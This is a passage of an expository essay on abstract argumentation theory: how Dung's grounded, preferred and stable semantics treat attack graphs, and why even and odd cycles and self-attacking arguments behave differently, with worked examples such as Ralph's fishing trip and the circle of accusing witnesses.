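# Attack cycles and self-attacking arguments: how argumentation semantics handle them, and how to score circular AI debates

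## How attack graphs decide which arguments to accept

Abstract argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence research on how to settle a set of conflicting arguments. It represents them as an attack graph, in which the nodes are arguments and the arrows show which argument attacks which. The technical literature calls this graph an argumentation framework. A semantics is a rule that determines which sets of arguments in the graph a reasoner may accept together, and each set it allows is called an extension. There are many semantics, and they can allow different extensions for the same graph.

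The field took its present form from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). Dung set out to give a scientific account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is to blame for the lack of negotiations. The first says that her government cannot negotiate with a government that does not recognise it. The second answers that her government does not recognise his either. Neither can claim victory at this point without hurting their own position, because the same reasoning applies to both governments. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. If the exchange stops there, she has had the last word and has made her case.

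### Keeping only the attacks

Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments. In his theory, an argument is "an abstract entity", and all that matters is which arguments it attacks and which attack it. Formally, an attack graph is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of ordered pairs from A, with (x, y) in R when x attacks y.

Ignoring the content of the arguments makes the theory much more general. A retrospective that appeared 25 years later under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, sets out three short debates about vegetarianism, vaccination, and which of two drugs to give a patient. Each debate has four arguments, with the same pattern of arrows between them. A rule that works from the arrows alone must therefore treat all three alike. Dung also applied his theory beyond debates. He showed that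 its special cases include several existing systems for reasoning with incomplete information and parts of game theory, where one division of the winnings "attacks" another if some coalition would prefer it and could enforce it.

*Introducing the Special Issue on 20 Years of Argument-Based Inference* (Caminada and Giacomin, 2014) describes three steps: building the arguments and attacks from some body of information, choosing which arguments to accept, and reading off the conclusions of the accepted ones. A semantics does only the second step.

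That division of labour has drawn criticism, some of it fair. The graph records conflicts between pairs of arguments, but some conflicts involve three. Suppose three arguments conclude that Ann, Ben and Carla will each be in a boat that holds two. Any two of these conclusions are compatible, so a careless first step draws no arrows, and the second step then accepts all three arguments. Caminada and Giacomin answer that the construction of the graph and the choice of semantics have to fit each other, and they point to several systems whose conclusions have been proved consistent. The basic theory also doesn't assign strengths to attacks. Dung expected some attacks to prove more "deadly" than others, and left the matter to later work.

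### Conflict-free sets, defence and admissible sets

A small example makes the definitions easier to follow. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, uses a story about a man named Ralph, who normally goes fishing on Sundays. On Mother's Day he typically visits his parents instead, but in the spring of every leap year his parents go away on vacation. Today is a Sunday, it is Mother's Day, and the year is a leap year. That gives three arguments:

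- a: Ralph goes fishing, because it is Sunday.
- b: Ralph does not go fishing, because it is Mother's Day and he is visiting his parents.
- c: Ralph cannot visit his parents, because it is a leap year and they are away.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. Nothing attacks c.

If S is a set of arguments, then S⁺ is the set of all arguments that S attacks, meaning those with at least one attacker in S. If x is a single argument, then x⁻ is the set of its attackers.

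A set is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member:

S ∩ S⁺ = ∅

Of the eight possible sets in Ralph's case, five pass: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. Any set that contains b together with a or c fails.

Conflict-freeness only asks that the members get along with each other. {b} passes, even though c attacks b and b has no reply. Defence deals with attacks from outside. A set S defends an argument x if S attacks every attacker of x:

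x⁻ ⊆ S⁺

So the set {c} defends a, because c attacks b, the only attacker of a. Every set defends c, even the empty set, because c has no attackers. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. Dung calls F the characteristic function of the graph.

An admissible set puts the two requirements together. It is conflict-free and it defends all its members:

S ∩ S⁺ = ∅ and S ⊆ F(S)

Three sets are admissible in the example: the empty set, {c} and {a, c}. The set {a} is not admissible because a needs c to defend it against b, and {b} is not admissible because nothing attacks c. The empty set is admissible in every attack graph because it has no members to defend.

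Admissible sets can grow safely. If an admissible set S defends some further argument x, then S with x added is still admissible, and it still defends everything that S defended before. Dung calls this the Fundamental Lemma, and the heart of the proof is short. Suppose that adding x created a conflict. If a member of S attacked x, then S, which defends x, would have to attack that member, and S would have been in conflict with itself all along. If instead x attacked a member of S, then S would have to attack x in reply, which leads straight back to the first case. (If x attacked itself, S would again have to attack x, with the same result.)

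### Four semantics

Admissibility is a minimum standard, so a reasoner can meet it while ignoring arguments she could defend. Dung's four semantics have different rules for which of these arguments to accept.

A complete extension leaves nothing defensible out. It is a conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends:

S = F(S)

Dung's gloss is that this captures a confident reasoner, one who believes everything she can defend.

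The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. It holds what a reasoner cannot avoid accepting once she agrees to play by these rules. Every graph has exactly one, and in a finite graph it can be built from the bottom up. Start with the arguments that have no attackers, add whatever those defend, add whatever the enlarged set defends, and stop when nothing new turns up:

G = F(∅) ∪ F(F(∅)) ∪ F(F(F(∅))) ∪ …

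A preferred extension goes the other way and accepts as much as possible. It is an admissible set that fits inside no larger admissible set:

S is admissible, and no admissible T has S ⊂ T

One set is "larger" than another here if it contains everything in the other and more, so a graph can have several preferred extensions of different sizes. Every graph has at least one. *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) and some other texts instead define preferred extensions as the largest complete extensions. By the Fundamental Lemma, an admissible set that leaves out an argument it defends can still grow, so the two definitions pick out the same sets.

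A stable extension is the most demanding of the four. It is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so that every argument is either in the set or under attack from it:

S⁺ = A \ S

A graph may have no stable extension, and Dung argues that this does not prove the graph was drawn wrongly. He reports that logic programmers of the time commonly thought a body of knowledge with no stable reading must contain a mistake. His counterexample comes from game theory, where the classic solutions that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined for cooperative games are stable extensions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern believed that every such game had a solution, but about twenty years later Lucas constructed a ten-person game with none. Shubik then argued that games of this sort model meaningful economic systems.

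Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and every complete extension contains the grounded extension. Researchers are still studying exactly when the stable and preferred extensions coincide. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) approaches the question through the paths in the graph.

### Ralph's Sunday, step by step

The grounded extension comes first, since it is the one that can be built mechanically.

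1. Nothing attacks c, so F(∅) = {c}. Accept c.
2. c attacks b, so b is rejected.
3. The only attacker of a is b, and c has dealt with b. So F({c}) = {a, c}. Accept a.
4. F({a, c}) is {a, c} again, and the construction stops.

The grounded extension is {a, c}. Of the three admissible sets, only {a, c} is complete, because the empty set defends c but leaves it out, and {c} defends a but leaves it out. Since {a, c} is also the largest admissible set, it is the only preferred extension. It is stable because c attacks b, the only argument outside it. All four semantics accept a and c and reject b, so Ralph goes fishing.

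When a is the only argument, it is acceptable. Adding b makes a unacceptable, and then adding c makes a acceptable again, even though c contains nothing about fishing. This last effect is called reinstatement. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic because an extra argument can cancel a conclusion, which an extra premise never does in ordinary deduction.

The four semantics agree on more than this small example. Dung proved that a graph has exactly one complete extension, which is also its only preferred and only stable extension, whenever no argument can be traced back through an endless sequence of attackers. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin point out in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* that, in a finite graph, this condition means that the attacks form no cycles.

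### Labels

The same ideas have a second form that many people find easier to work with. Instead of collecting sets, give each argument one of three labels: in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. A complete labelling obeys two rules, which Caminada states as follows in substance:

- x is in exactly when all its attackers are out.
- x is out exactly when at least one of its attackers is in.

An argument that satisfies neither condition is undecided. In Ralph's case, c must be in because it has no attackers, so the condition that all its attackers are out holds trivially. Then b must be out, and a must be in. This is the only complete labelling. Marking all three arguments undecided would violate the first rule, which requires c to be in.

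Complete labellings match complete extensions one for one. Given a complete extension S, the arguments in S are in, those in S⁺ are out, and the rest are undecided. The other three semantics then amount to a preference among complete labellings. The grounded labelling has the fewest arguments in, and also the most undecided. A preferred labelling has as many in as possible, and a stable labelling has none undecided. (Fewest and most are again a matter of containment.)

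An argument can be missing from an extension because an accepted argument attacks it or because its status is still undecided. The philosopher John Pollock called arguments of the first kind "defeated outright" and those of the second "provisionally defeated". Labels distinguish the two kinds, but a reader who sees only the set of accepted arguments has to check the graph to tell them apart.

### When there is more than one extension

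Ralph's Sunday has one extension under every semantics. Other graphs have several; two arguments that attack each other, for instance, give two preferred extensions with one argument in each. A reasoner who wants a single answer about an argument x then needs a further rule, and there are two standard ones. Sceptical acceptance requires x to belong to every extension, and credulous acceptance requires it to belong to at least one. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the extensions that the chosen semantics allows:

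x is sceptically accepted if x ∈ E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ

x is credulously accepted if x ∈ E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ

The sceptical and credulous rules agree when there is only one extension. When there are several, the sceptical rule may accept very few arguments. The credulous rule may accept two arguments that no single extension contains together, so the arguments it accepts may not form a position that anyone could hold. Some semantics, such as stable semantics, sometimes yield no extension. Every argument, however absurd, then counts as being "in every extension", so the sceptical rule would accept it. Baroni and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the two rules only when at least one extension exists.

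They also describe a finer scheme, which lists all the labels an argument receives across the complete labellings. An argument that is always in gets a strong accept, and one that is sometimes in and sometimes undecided gets a weak accept. Strong and weak reject are defined the same way, with out in place of in. The two remaining statuses are for arguments that are always undecided and arguments that receive all three labels. No argument can receive only in and out, because an argument that receives both is undecided in the grounded labelling.

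### What counts as a verdict

A verdict here labels each claim accepted, rejected or undecided. A claim's status comes from the status of the arguments for it, but the two can differ, since a claim may be supported by one argument in one extension and by a different argument in another. A verdict doesn't always determine a winner. If two people are arguing over one claim and it is accepted, it is natural to say that its defender won. If it is undecided, the winner depends on who carries the burden of proof, which the attack graph doesn't specify. The graph also doesn't settle who wins when each side has some arguments that survive and some that do not. Statuses can be linked exactly to winning only if the rules of the discussion are fixed in advance. Caminada's *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion* does this for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics.

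Ralph's case was easy because the construction of the grounded extension starts from unattacked arguments, and nothing attacks c. Dung's proof that the four semantics agree also relies on unattacked arguments. Suppose the grounded extension neither contains nor attacks some argument x. Then x must have an attacker that the extension also neither contains nor attacks, since otherwise the extension would have either defended x or attacked it. That attacker must have another such attacker, and so on without end. In Ralph's graph, tracing the attackers back soon leads to c, which has none, so no such x exists. What should a reasoner accept when every argument in the chain has an attacker?

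## Even and odd cycles, and whether the difference should matter

Two arguments that attack each other are enough to stop the construction of the grounded extension before it starts. The standard example concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican:

- a: Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker and Quakers typically are.
- b: Nixon was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican and Republicans typically are not.

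Each conclusion denies the other, so a attacks b and b attacks a. Logicians call this graph the Nixon diamond. Both arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. But {a} and {b} are each admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. These two sets are the preferred extensions, and both are stable because each attacks the one argument it leaves out. The credulous rule accepts both a and b, and the sceptical rule accepts neither.

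Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, concludes that a reasoner with equally good reasons for two conflicting beliefs should first record the tie, and only then decide how to act on it. He imagines two equally reliable friends, Smith, who says that it is raining outside, and Jones, who says that it is sunny. Someone who admitted having no better reason to believe Smith than Jones, but chose to believe Smith anyway, would not seem rational. Pollock allows that an arbitrary choice can be fine when the question is what to do, as when choosing between two equally good picnic sites. But if two diseases are equally likely and the wrong treatment would be worse than none, a doctor should wait.

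The grounded extension also records the tie, but a slightly larger graph shows why preferred extensions are useful. Let a and b attack each other as before, let both attack c, and let c attack d. The grounded extension is still empty. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}, and d belongs to both. Baroni and Giacomin, in *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation*, hold that d deserves acceptance because c is defeated whichever way the conflict between a and b is resolved. They cite a proof by Schlechta that no semantics with only one extension per graph can deal properly with cases like this.

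### Why an odd cycle has no winner

A longer cycle behaves like the Nixon diamond only if it has an even number of arguments. Take n arguments in a circle, each attacking only the next, so that each argument's only attacker is the one before it. Suppose an admissible set S contains an argument x.

1. S has to defend x, so it must attack the argument just before x.
2. Only one argument does that, the one two places before x. So S contains it.
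3. The same reasoning applies to that argument, so S also contains the arguments four places before x, six places before x, and so on.

If n is odd, then n − 1 is even, and S must contain the argument n − 1 places before x. On a circle of n places, going back n − 1 places is the same as going forward one. So S contains the very argument that x attacks, and it is not conflict-free after all. The only admissible set is therefore the empty set. It is the only preferred extension, and it is not stable because it attacks nothing. An odd cycle on its own has no stable extension. (The proof also covers n = 1, where x is its own target.)

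If n is even, the backward steps pick out every second argument and return to x after n/2 moves. The resulting set is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it, so it is stable. There are two such sets, and they are the only preferred extensions.

Labelling the arguments gives the same result. An argument labelled "in" makes the next one "out", and an argument labelled "out" makes the next one "in". The label switches n times in one lap of the cycle, so it returns to its starting value only if n is even. Labelling every argument "undecided" works for any n.

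### Graphs without odd cycles

A finite graph with no odd cycle has at least one stable extension, and its preferred and stable extensions coincide, even when cycles overlap or arguments outside a cycle interfere with it. The existence of a stable extension follows from a theorem that Moses Richardson published in 1953, long before argumentation frameworks existed. In 1995, Dung proved a more general result about when preferred and stable extensions coincide, and Young (2020), in *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, shows how the statement about odd cycles follows from it.

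There is also a direct proof. Suppose that E is a preferred extension that is not stable, and let U be the set of arguments that E neither contains nor attacks.

1. Every argument in U has an attacker in U. If one did not, E would defend it, and by the Fundamental Lemma E could grow.
2. Because the graph is finite, U contains a group C of arguments that can all reach one another along attacks, and that no other argument in U attacks.
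3. Pick an argument x in C, and sort C into two halves according to whether the paths from x within C have even or odd length. No argument falls into both halves. If paths of both kinds led to it, one of them, followed by a path back to x, would make a circuit of odd length, and every such circuit contains an odd cycle. So all attacks within C run from one half to the other.
4. Let S be one of the halves. It is conflict-free. Any attacker of S within U lies in the other half and has an attacker of its own, which must lie in S. E already attacks any attacker from outside U. So S and E together can answer every attack.
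5. S and E don't conflict. E attacks nothing in U, and if S attacked E, then E would have to attack S in reply. Together they form an admissible set larger than E, which contradicts the assumption that E is preferred.

The proof requires a finite graph. Suppose there are infinitely many arguments, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each one attacks all those with smaller numbers. This graph has no cycles, but it has no stable extension either. A stable extension that accepted argument 5 would have to reject argument 6, which attacks 5. To reject 6, it would have to accept an argument that attacks 6, and that argument would also attack 5. The same reasoning rules out accepting any other argument. Accepting nothing also fails, because a stable extension must attack every argument it rejects.

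*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) lists a theorem of Dunne and Bench-Capon that a finite graph with no even cycle has exactly one preferred extension. A finite graph with rival preferred extensions must therefore contain an even cycle. An odd cycle is necessary for a finite graph to have no stable extension.

### Breaking an odd cycle from outside

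The converse is false, since a graph with an odd cycle may still have a stable extension. In Young's example, a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a, and a fourth argument, e, also attacks a. Nothing attacks e, so it is in. Then a is out, b is in because a was its only attacker, and c is out because b attacks it. The set {e, b} is the grounded extension, the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

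An example from Cayrol and colleagues is less tidy. Keep the cycle of a, b and c, but replace e with two arguments x and y that attack each other, and let y attack a. There are now two preferred extensions:

- {y, b}, in which y defeats both x and a, which leaves b free to defeat c. This one is stable.
- {x}, in which x has defeated y. Nothing breaks the cycle, and a, b and c stay undecided. This one is not stable.

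A reasoner who insists on stable extensions would conclude here that y is right and x is wrong, even though nothing in their conflict favours y. They would do so only because accepting y resolves a cycle elsewhere in the graph that would otherwise rule out a stable extension.

### How one odd cycle can spoil everything

An isolated odd cycle does more damage under stable semantics. Ralph's three arguments about going fishing on a leap-year Mother's Day have a single stable extension, {a, c}. Suppose the same graph also contains three witnesses from an unrelated court case, each discrediting the next in a cycle, with no attacks between the two groups. A stable extension of the combined graph must combine a stable extension from each group. The witnesses' group has none, so the whole graph has none, and we lose the verdict about the fishing. In general, the number of stable extensions of two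 unconnected graphs taken together is the product of their separate numbers.

A graph contaminates a semantics if adding it to an unrelated graph gives the same result whatever the unrelated graph contains. A semantics is crash resistant if no graph contaminates it. Stable semantics is not crash resistant, because a single isolated odd cycle leaves the whole graph with no stable extension. Preferred semantics is crash resistant, because each unconnected part of a graph has at least one preferred extension, and the preferred extensions of the whole graph are all the combinations of one from each part. Ralph therefore still goes fishing while the witnesses remain undecided.

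In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) raises the same complaint about an argument that defeats itself, which surely should not defeat unrelated arguments. This seems right to me as a matter of design as well as logic, since a large body of information will often contain a problem like this somewhere.

Someone who wants a stable extension can try to repair the graph. Schulz, in *On Stable Labellings and Odd-Length Cycles in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, shows that some odd cycles need no repair. In her example, a, b and c form one cycle of three, d, e and f form another, and b attacks d. All six arguments are undecided. Deleting b's attack on c makes c in, a out, b in, d out, e in and f out. The second cycle is still there, but its arguments are now decided because b is in and attacks d. Changing only the second cycle would not produce a stable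 extension, because the first would stay undecided. Schulz finds the cycles responsible by tracing undecided attackers backwards until she reaches a group with no undecided attackers outside itself. Repairing one group may reveal another that needs repair, and in the worst case every odd cycle in the graph has to be repaired in turn.

### Which odd cycles cause trouble

Checking whether preferred and stable semantics agree on a finite graph is computationally hard, so researchers look for visible features that guarantee agreement. Yan Zhang and Kehan Liu find such features in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* by generalising the split into halves.

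We choose a class of paths, such as all those of even length, and say that x precedes y if one chosen path leads to y from x and another leads to y from some argument that x attacks. (For even paths, x then both defends and attacks y indirectly. Dung called such arguments controversial.) If nothing precedes y, the arguments from which a chosen path leads to y cannot attack one another, because the attacker would then precede y. If extending a chosen path backwards by two attacks always gives another chosen path, these arguments also attack all their attackers. They therefore form an admissible set, which can serve as S in the proof above. So if no argument attacks itself and no chain of predecessors goes back forever, every preferred extension is stable.

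Odd cycles cause much less trouble when they contain mutual attacks. If every odd cycle in a finite graph contains at least two mutual attacks, the two semantics agree. For example, three arguments that all attack one another form an odd cycle, yet each of them on its own is a stable extension. More generally, a finite graph has a stable extension if and only if some admissible set attacks every odd cycle that contains at most one mutual attack. In the example with x and y, the set {y} does this. No admissible set can attack an isolated odd cycle of one-way attacks.

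A further condition covers the cycle that e breaks from outside. In this example, a has two attackers, c and e. Nothing attacks e, while b attacks c, so e's attackers are a proper subset of c's, and in this sense e beats c as an attacker of a. The paper proves that cycles of one-way attacks can't make the semantics disagree if each one includes an attack by an argument that another attacker of the same target beats. The cycle of a, b and c meets this condition because it includes c's attack on a, and e beats c. The condition is useful because it can hold in a graph with many odd cycles, where the older theorem doesn't apply.

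### Three witnesses or four

Preferred semantics survives all this fairly well. It always provides an extension, and an isolated cycle does not disturb the rest of the graph. The harder cases are those in which a cycle attacks something outside itself. Baroni and Giacomin discuss one that they adapt from Pollock, about witnesses who question one another's reliability. With some details filled in, the arguments are these:

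- a: Witness B is unreliable, because witness A says so.
- b: Witness C is unreliable, because B says so.
- c: Witness A is unreliable, because C says so.
- p: It was raining at the time, because A says so.
- q: It was not raining at the time, because a bystander says so.

Here a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. The argument c also attacks p, because p and a both rest on A's word. Pollock calls this kind of attack undercutting. The argument c disputes that A's word is a good reason to think it was raining, but does not deny that it was raining. The arguments p and q attack each other because their conclusions conflict.

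The parity proof shows that no admissible set contains a, b or c, so none can defend p against c. Only p attacks the bystander's argument q, and q attacks p in return. So {q} is the only preferred extension, and we conclude under the sceptical rule that it was not raining.

Adding a fourth witness, D, makes the cycle even. C now accuses D instead of A, and D accuses A. The new argument d, that A is unreliable because D says so, attacks a and p. A reasoner can now side with A and C or with B and D. Siding with B and D rules out p and leaves q. Siding with A and C rules out d, which leaves p and q in the same position as the two arguments about Nixon.

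| | Three witnesses | Four witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | ∅ | ∅ |
| Preferred extensions | {q} | {a, c, p}, {a, c, q}, {b, d, q} |
| Stable extensions | none | the same three |
| Sceptically accepted (preferred) | q | nothing |
| Credulously accepted (preferred) | q | every argument |

A fifth witness in the circle would make q the winner again, and a sixth would take the victory away.

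### The case for equal treatment

Baroni and Giacomin find this counterintuitive, and their objection has four premises:

1. The two cases differ only in how many witnesses accuse one another.
2. That number has no bearing on whether to accept q.
3. Cases that differ only in something that has no bearing on a verdict should receive the same verdict.
4. Preferred semantics accepts q sceptically in one case and not in the other.

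Preferred semantics therefore gives the wrong result in at least one of the cases. The fourth premise is a calculation, and few people would reject the third, so whether to accept the argument depends mainly on the second, which Baroni and Giacomin offer as an intuition.

Pollock's principle of collective defeat gives it some support. According to this principle, a reasoner should accept none of the arguments in a group if every one of them has an attacker in the group and no undefeated argument from outside attacks any of them. This applies whether the group is odd or even. In both witness cases the principle covers the whole graph, so nobody should conclude anything about the rain.

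But the principle is too strong for anyone who shares the earlier intuition that d should be accepted, because d's only attacker is defeated whichever way a conflict is resolved. In that graph too, every argument has an attacker in the group, so the principle rules out d. Pollock moved to an account that considers all the largest consistent ways of marking arguments defeated or undefeated, and accepts the arguments that are undefeated in every one. This account accepts d, but it again treats odd and even cycles differently, because an odd cycle cannot be marked consistently. Pollock's 2001 paper lists odd cycles of defeat among the examples that cause problems, and he went on to propose a new semantics in response.

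The grounded extension is empty for any number of witnesses, so equal treatment is easy to achieve on its own, but it is hard to combine with accepting d. Baroni and Giacomin consider dropping the requirement of defence and using the largest conflict-free sets instead of the largest admissible ones. This treats the witnesses alike, but it fails on Ralph's Sunday, where the largest conflict-free sets are {a, c} and {b}. These share no member, so the sceptical rule would no longer accept even c, which nothing attacks. Their own solution, CF2 semantics, relaxes defence only inside cycles, and it accepts nothing sceptically in either witness case.

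The objection also doesn't show which verdict is wrong. Treating the cases alike doesn't require a tie in both, since one could instead accept q in both. The case for accepting q is that the bystander is the only person in the story whom nobody has accused, and that with four witnesses q belongs to two of the three preferred extensions.

### Dilemmas and paradoxes

In *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, Bench-Capon rejects the second premise. He sees an even cycle as a dilemma, in which a reasoner may choose either side, and an odd cycle as a paradox, in which any choice undermines itself. On this view, a semantics ought to treat the two differently.

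His examples add one speaker at a time. If John says that everything he says is false, this is a version of the liar paradox, and we should believe nothing on his word. If John and Mary each say that the other's statement is false, we can believe either John or Mary. When Robin joins, John denies what Robin says, Robin denies what Mary says, and Mary denies what John says. If John's statement is true, Robin's is false, so Mary's is true, so John's is false. If we instead assume that John's statement is false, the same reasoning makes it true. With four speakers we can again choose whom to believe, this time between the two men and the two women, and with five the paradox returns.

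Bench-Capon then gives a case with the same structure as the witness example. John says that he was born in Colchester, and Lesley, whom nobody in the circle has mentioned, says that he was not. With five people in the circle, a reasoner cannot coherently believe John about anything, so nothing seriously challenges Lesley's statement. With four, a reasoner may side with the men, and John's claim about his birthplace can then count against Lesley's. The number of people in the circle therefore affects whether John can be credible, and so whether anyone can challenge Lesley.

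Bench-Capon also gives a reason that doesn't depend on what the arguments say. In a chain whose first argument has no attacker, the arguments in odd positions are in and those in even positions are out. He treats a cycle as a chain that repeats. In a cycle of four, the argument in position 1 is in positions 5 and 9 on the next two laps, so its position is always odd and it stays in. In a cycle of five, it is in positions 6 and 11 on the next two laps, so it switches between in and out. An argument attacked by the cycle of five also switches, because the chain can leave the cycle on any lap. Bench-Capon concedes that this is meant to persuade and is not a proof. A critic can refuse to treat a cycle as a chain, since a cycle has no first argument.

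He also traces his intuitions to legal argument, where a court has to find for one party or the other, and accepts that people in other fields may reasonably have different ones. He notices that the wording of the question can affect the answer, which weakens the appeal to intuition on both sides. It sounds wrong that the status of arguments should depend on the parity of a cycle "to which they are unrelated", but it sounds equally strange to expect parity to make no difference to how a cycle behaves.

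### False statements and unreliable witnesses

The two sides use stories with a small but important difference. Bench-Capon's speakers accuse one another of saying something false, while the witnesses accuse one another of being unreliable, and an unreliable witness can still say something true.

With three witnesses, A may be reliable and the other two unreliable. A is then right about B, C's accusation against A is false, and B's accusation against C happens to be correct even though B is unreliable. All three may also be unreliable. Assuming that a reliable witness would not make a false accusation, the accusations rule out only that two of them are reliable. With four witnesses, A may again be reliable, alone or together with C, or may be unreliable. So in both cases A may or may not deserve belief, and neither case is paradoxical. The second premise seems much more plausible for this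 story than for Bench-Capon's liars.

The liars' statements are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of any two neighbours in the circle must be true. The witnesses' claims to reliability are contraries, so two neighbours cannot both be reliable, but they can both be unreliable. An attack graph uses the same arrow for both relations. Arisaka and Dauphin (2018), in *Abstractly Interpreting Argumentation Frameworks for Sharpening Extensions*, make this point about cycles in general and argue that the right semantics for a cycle depends on how the contents of its arguments are related.

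Arisaka and Dauphin's main example is a board meeting. One director wants the company to focus on its organisation, a second on its market performance and a third on its economic conduct. Each claims that their own concern determines another's, so the three arguments attack one another in a circle. All three also attack a colleague's proposal to let the company go bankrupt, and that proposal attacks a fifth argument, that the company needs a billion dollars in revenue this year. Preferred semantics accepts none of these arguments. Yet the three directors agree that the company should grow, and disagree only about how. Without deciding which director is right, Arisaka and Dauphin merge the three arguments into a single one for growth, which defeats the bankruptcy proposal and so makes the revenue argument acceptable.

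Arisaka and Dauphin also fill in the witness graph with claims about a single day. The three claims in the cycle are that there was a relentless downpour, that it was burning hot, and that all the employees ran a pleasant marathon. The claim about the heat also attacks the claim that nobody stayed indoors, which conflicts with the claim that many people enjoyed television at home. Preferred semantics accepts the claim about television, just as it accepts q. But the downpour and the heat are both kinds of harsh weather, and once Arisaka and Dauphin merge them, the cycle has two members and acceptance of the television claim is no longer guaranteed. The cycle's parity depends on how finely the weather is described, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to accept a claim about television.

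One might reply that the graph is wrong. A downpour and burning heat exclude each other, so the attacks in the cycle should be mutual. Each of the three weather claims can then defend itself, and the claim about television is no longer in every preferred extension. Bench-Capon warns that arguments with incompatible conclusions naturally attack each other, so it takes care to construct a plausible cycle of one-way attacks. He would look for a better way to draw the graph before inventing a new semantics, and he doubts that the troublesome cases come up often in practice.

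That advice resolves the weather example but not the witness example, because undercutting attacks are one-way. When A calls B unreliable, this undermines B's testimony even if B has said nothing about A.

A defender of preferred semantics can reply that A's possible reliability is not enough reason to rely on A, and that someone must also be able to answer the accusation against A. With four witnesses, C answers it by discrediting D. With three, the only person who discredits A's accuser is B, whom A has called unreliable, so A cannot use B's help. This difference is real and depends on parity, but it seems slight given how much it decides. In a circle of 100 witnesses, A's defence consists of 49 others who never mention A, and removing one person from the circle would destroy that defence and make the bystander win.

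If the liars and the witnesses should get different verdicts, no semantics can give both, because a semantics depends only on the pattern of attacks, which is the same in both cases. Whoever builds the graph would have to record the difference in some other way, as Arisaka and Dauphin do with their classification of contents.

The second premise, that the number of witnesses has no bearing on the verdict, should also hold when there is only one. Suppose A is the sole witness and says that nothing A says can be trusted. This argument attacks itself, and it also attacks p, since p rests on A's word. Preferred semantics again accepts q, and here Bench-Capon's intuition is easy to share. It would be odd to let A's report of rain still count against the bystander's report merely because we can't take A's warning at face value.

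## Arguments that attack themselves

An argument x attacks itself when the pair (x, x) is in R, which makes a cycle of length one. Because the set {x} contains a conflict, x belongs to no conflict-free set and so to no extension under any of Dung's four semantics. People therefore agree on how to treat the self-attacker but disagree about the other arguments it attacks. For example, if witness A says that nothing A says can be trusted, that statement attacks both itself and A's report of rain, and the dispute is over the report.

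Self-attack is easy to confuse with three other faults:

- **Falsehood.** On a Tuesday, the argument that Ralph is fishing because it is Sunday has a false premise, but nothing in it counts against itself. Conversely, a self-attacking argument can have a true conclusion. A may really be untrustworthy, but A's word can't be our reason for thinking so.
- **Circular justification.** Someone who trusts A because A claims to be trustworthy is using a conclusion to support itself. This is a poor reason, but it involves no contradiction. Dung's graphs record attacks and not support, so it produces no arrow.
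- **Inconsistency over time.** A debater who first argues that a bridge is safe and later argues that it isn't has given two arguments that attack each other. That is an even cycle, and a reasoner may accept either argument. A self-attack arises only if a single argument relies on both claims.

Self-attack often comes from a claim so general that it covers its own source, as when a witness says that no witness can be believed. Philosophers object to some general doctrines on the same grounds. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) discusses Siegel's objection to relativism about knowledge, which is that if relativism is right, no claim, including relativism itself, has a justification that holds for everyone.

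### How self-attacks arise from rules and premises

In most systems that build arguments from rules and premises, an argument consists of steps, and an attack on one step is also an attack on every larger argument that contains it. An argument that attacks one of its own steps therefore attacks itself. Pollock, in *Self-Defeating Arguments*, distinguishes three ways in which this can happen:

1. An earlier step is a reason not to draw the final inference. An argument might note that a wall looks red, and that it stands under red lights that make things look red, and still conclude that it is red.
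2. The argument relies on two steps that conflict. It might use both Smith's word that it is raining and Jones's word that it is sunny.
3. The final conclusion attacks an earlier step.

Pollock's example of the third kind is about an elephant. Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, and people generally tell the truth. We also know that Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. This gives three arguments, each of which contains the one before:

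- k: The elephant looks pink, because Robert says so.
- m: The elephant is pink, because it looks pink.
- s: Robert's word is no good here, because the elephant is pink and Robert is unreliable near pink elephants.

The argument s undercuts k. Since m and s both contain k, s also attacks m and itself.

### The self-attack example

The smallest graph that raises the problem has two arguments, s and t, and its only attacks are from s on itself and on t. The conflict-free sets are ∅ and {t}. To defend t, a set would have to attack s, but only s attacks s, and no conflict-free set contains s. So {t} is not admissible, and ∅ is the only admissible set. It is also the only complete, grounded and preferred extension. There is no stable extension, because neither ∅ nor {t} attacks s.

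The labels give the same result. If s were in, it would have an attacker that is in, so it would have to be out. If s were out, it would need an attacker that is in, but its only attacker is itself. So s is undecided, and so is t, because its only attacker is s.

By the same reasoning, in a graph of any size, if nothing else attacks s, no admissible set contains an argument that s attacks. If an unattacked argument u also attacked s, the grounded extension would be {u, t}, and it would be stable.

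Dung raised this case near the end of his 1995 paper. He noted that preferred semantics accepts neither argument, even though t should arguably be accepted because s defeats itself. He credited Pollock with a convincing analysis of why the problem matters, and left his own treatment for later.

### The argument for ignoring self-attackers

Dung's remark can be expanded into an argument with three premises:

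1. No reasoner can accept s, because no conflict-free set contains it.
2. A reasoner needs to answer only those attackers that some reasoner could accept.
3. The only attacker of t is s.

A reasoner may therefore accept t without answering s. The first premise follows from the definition and the third describes the graph, so this conclusion depends on whether the second is true.

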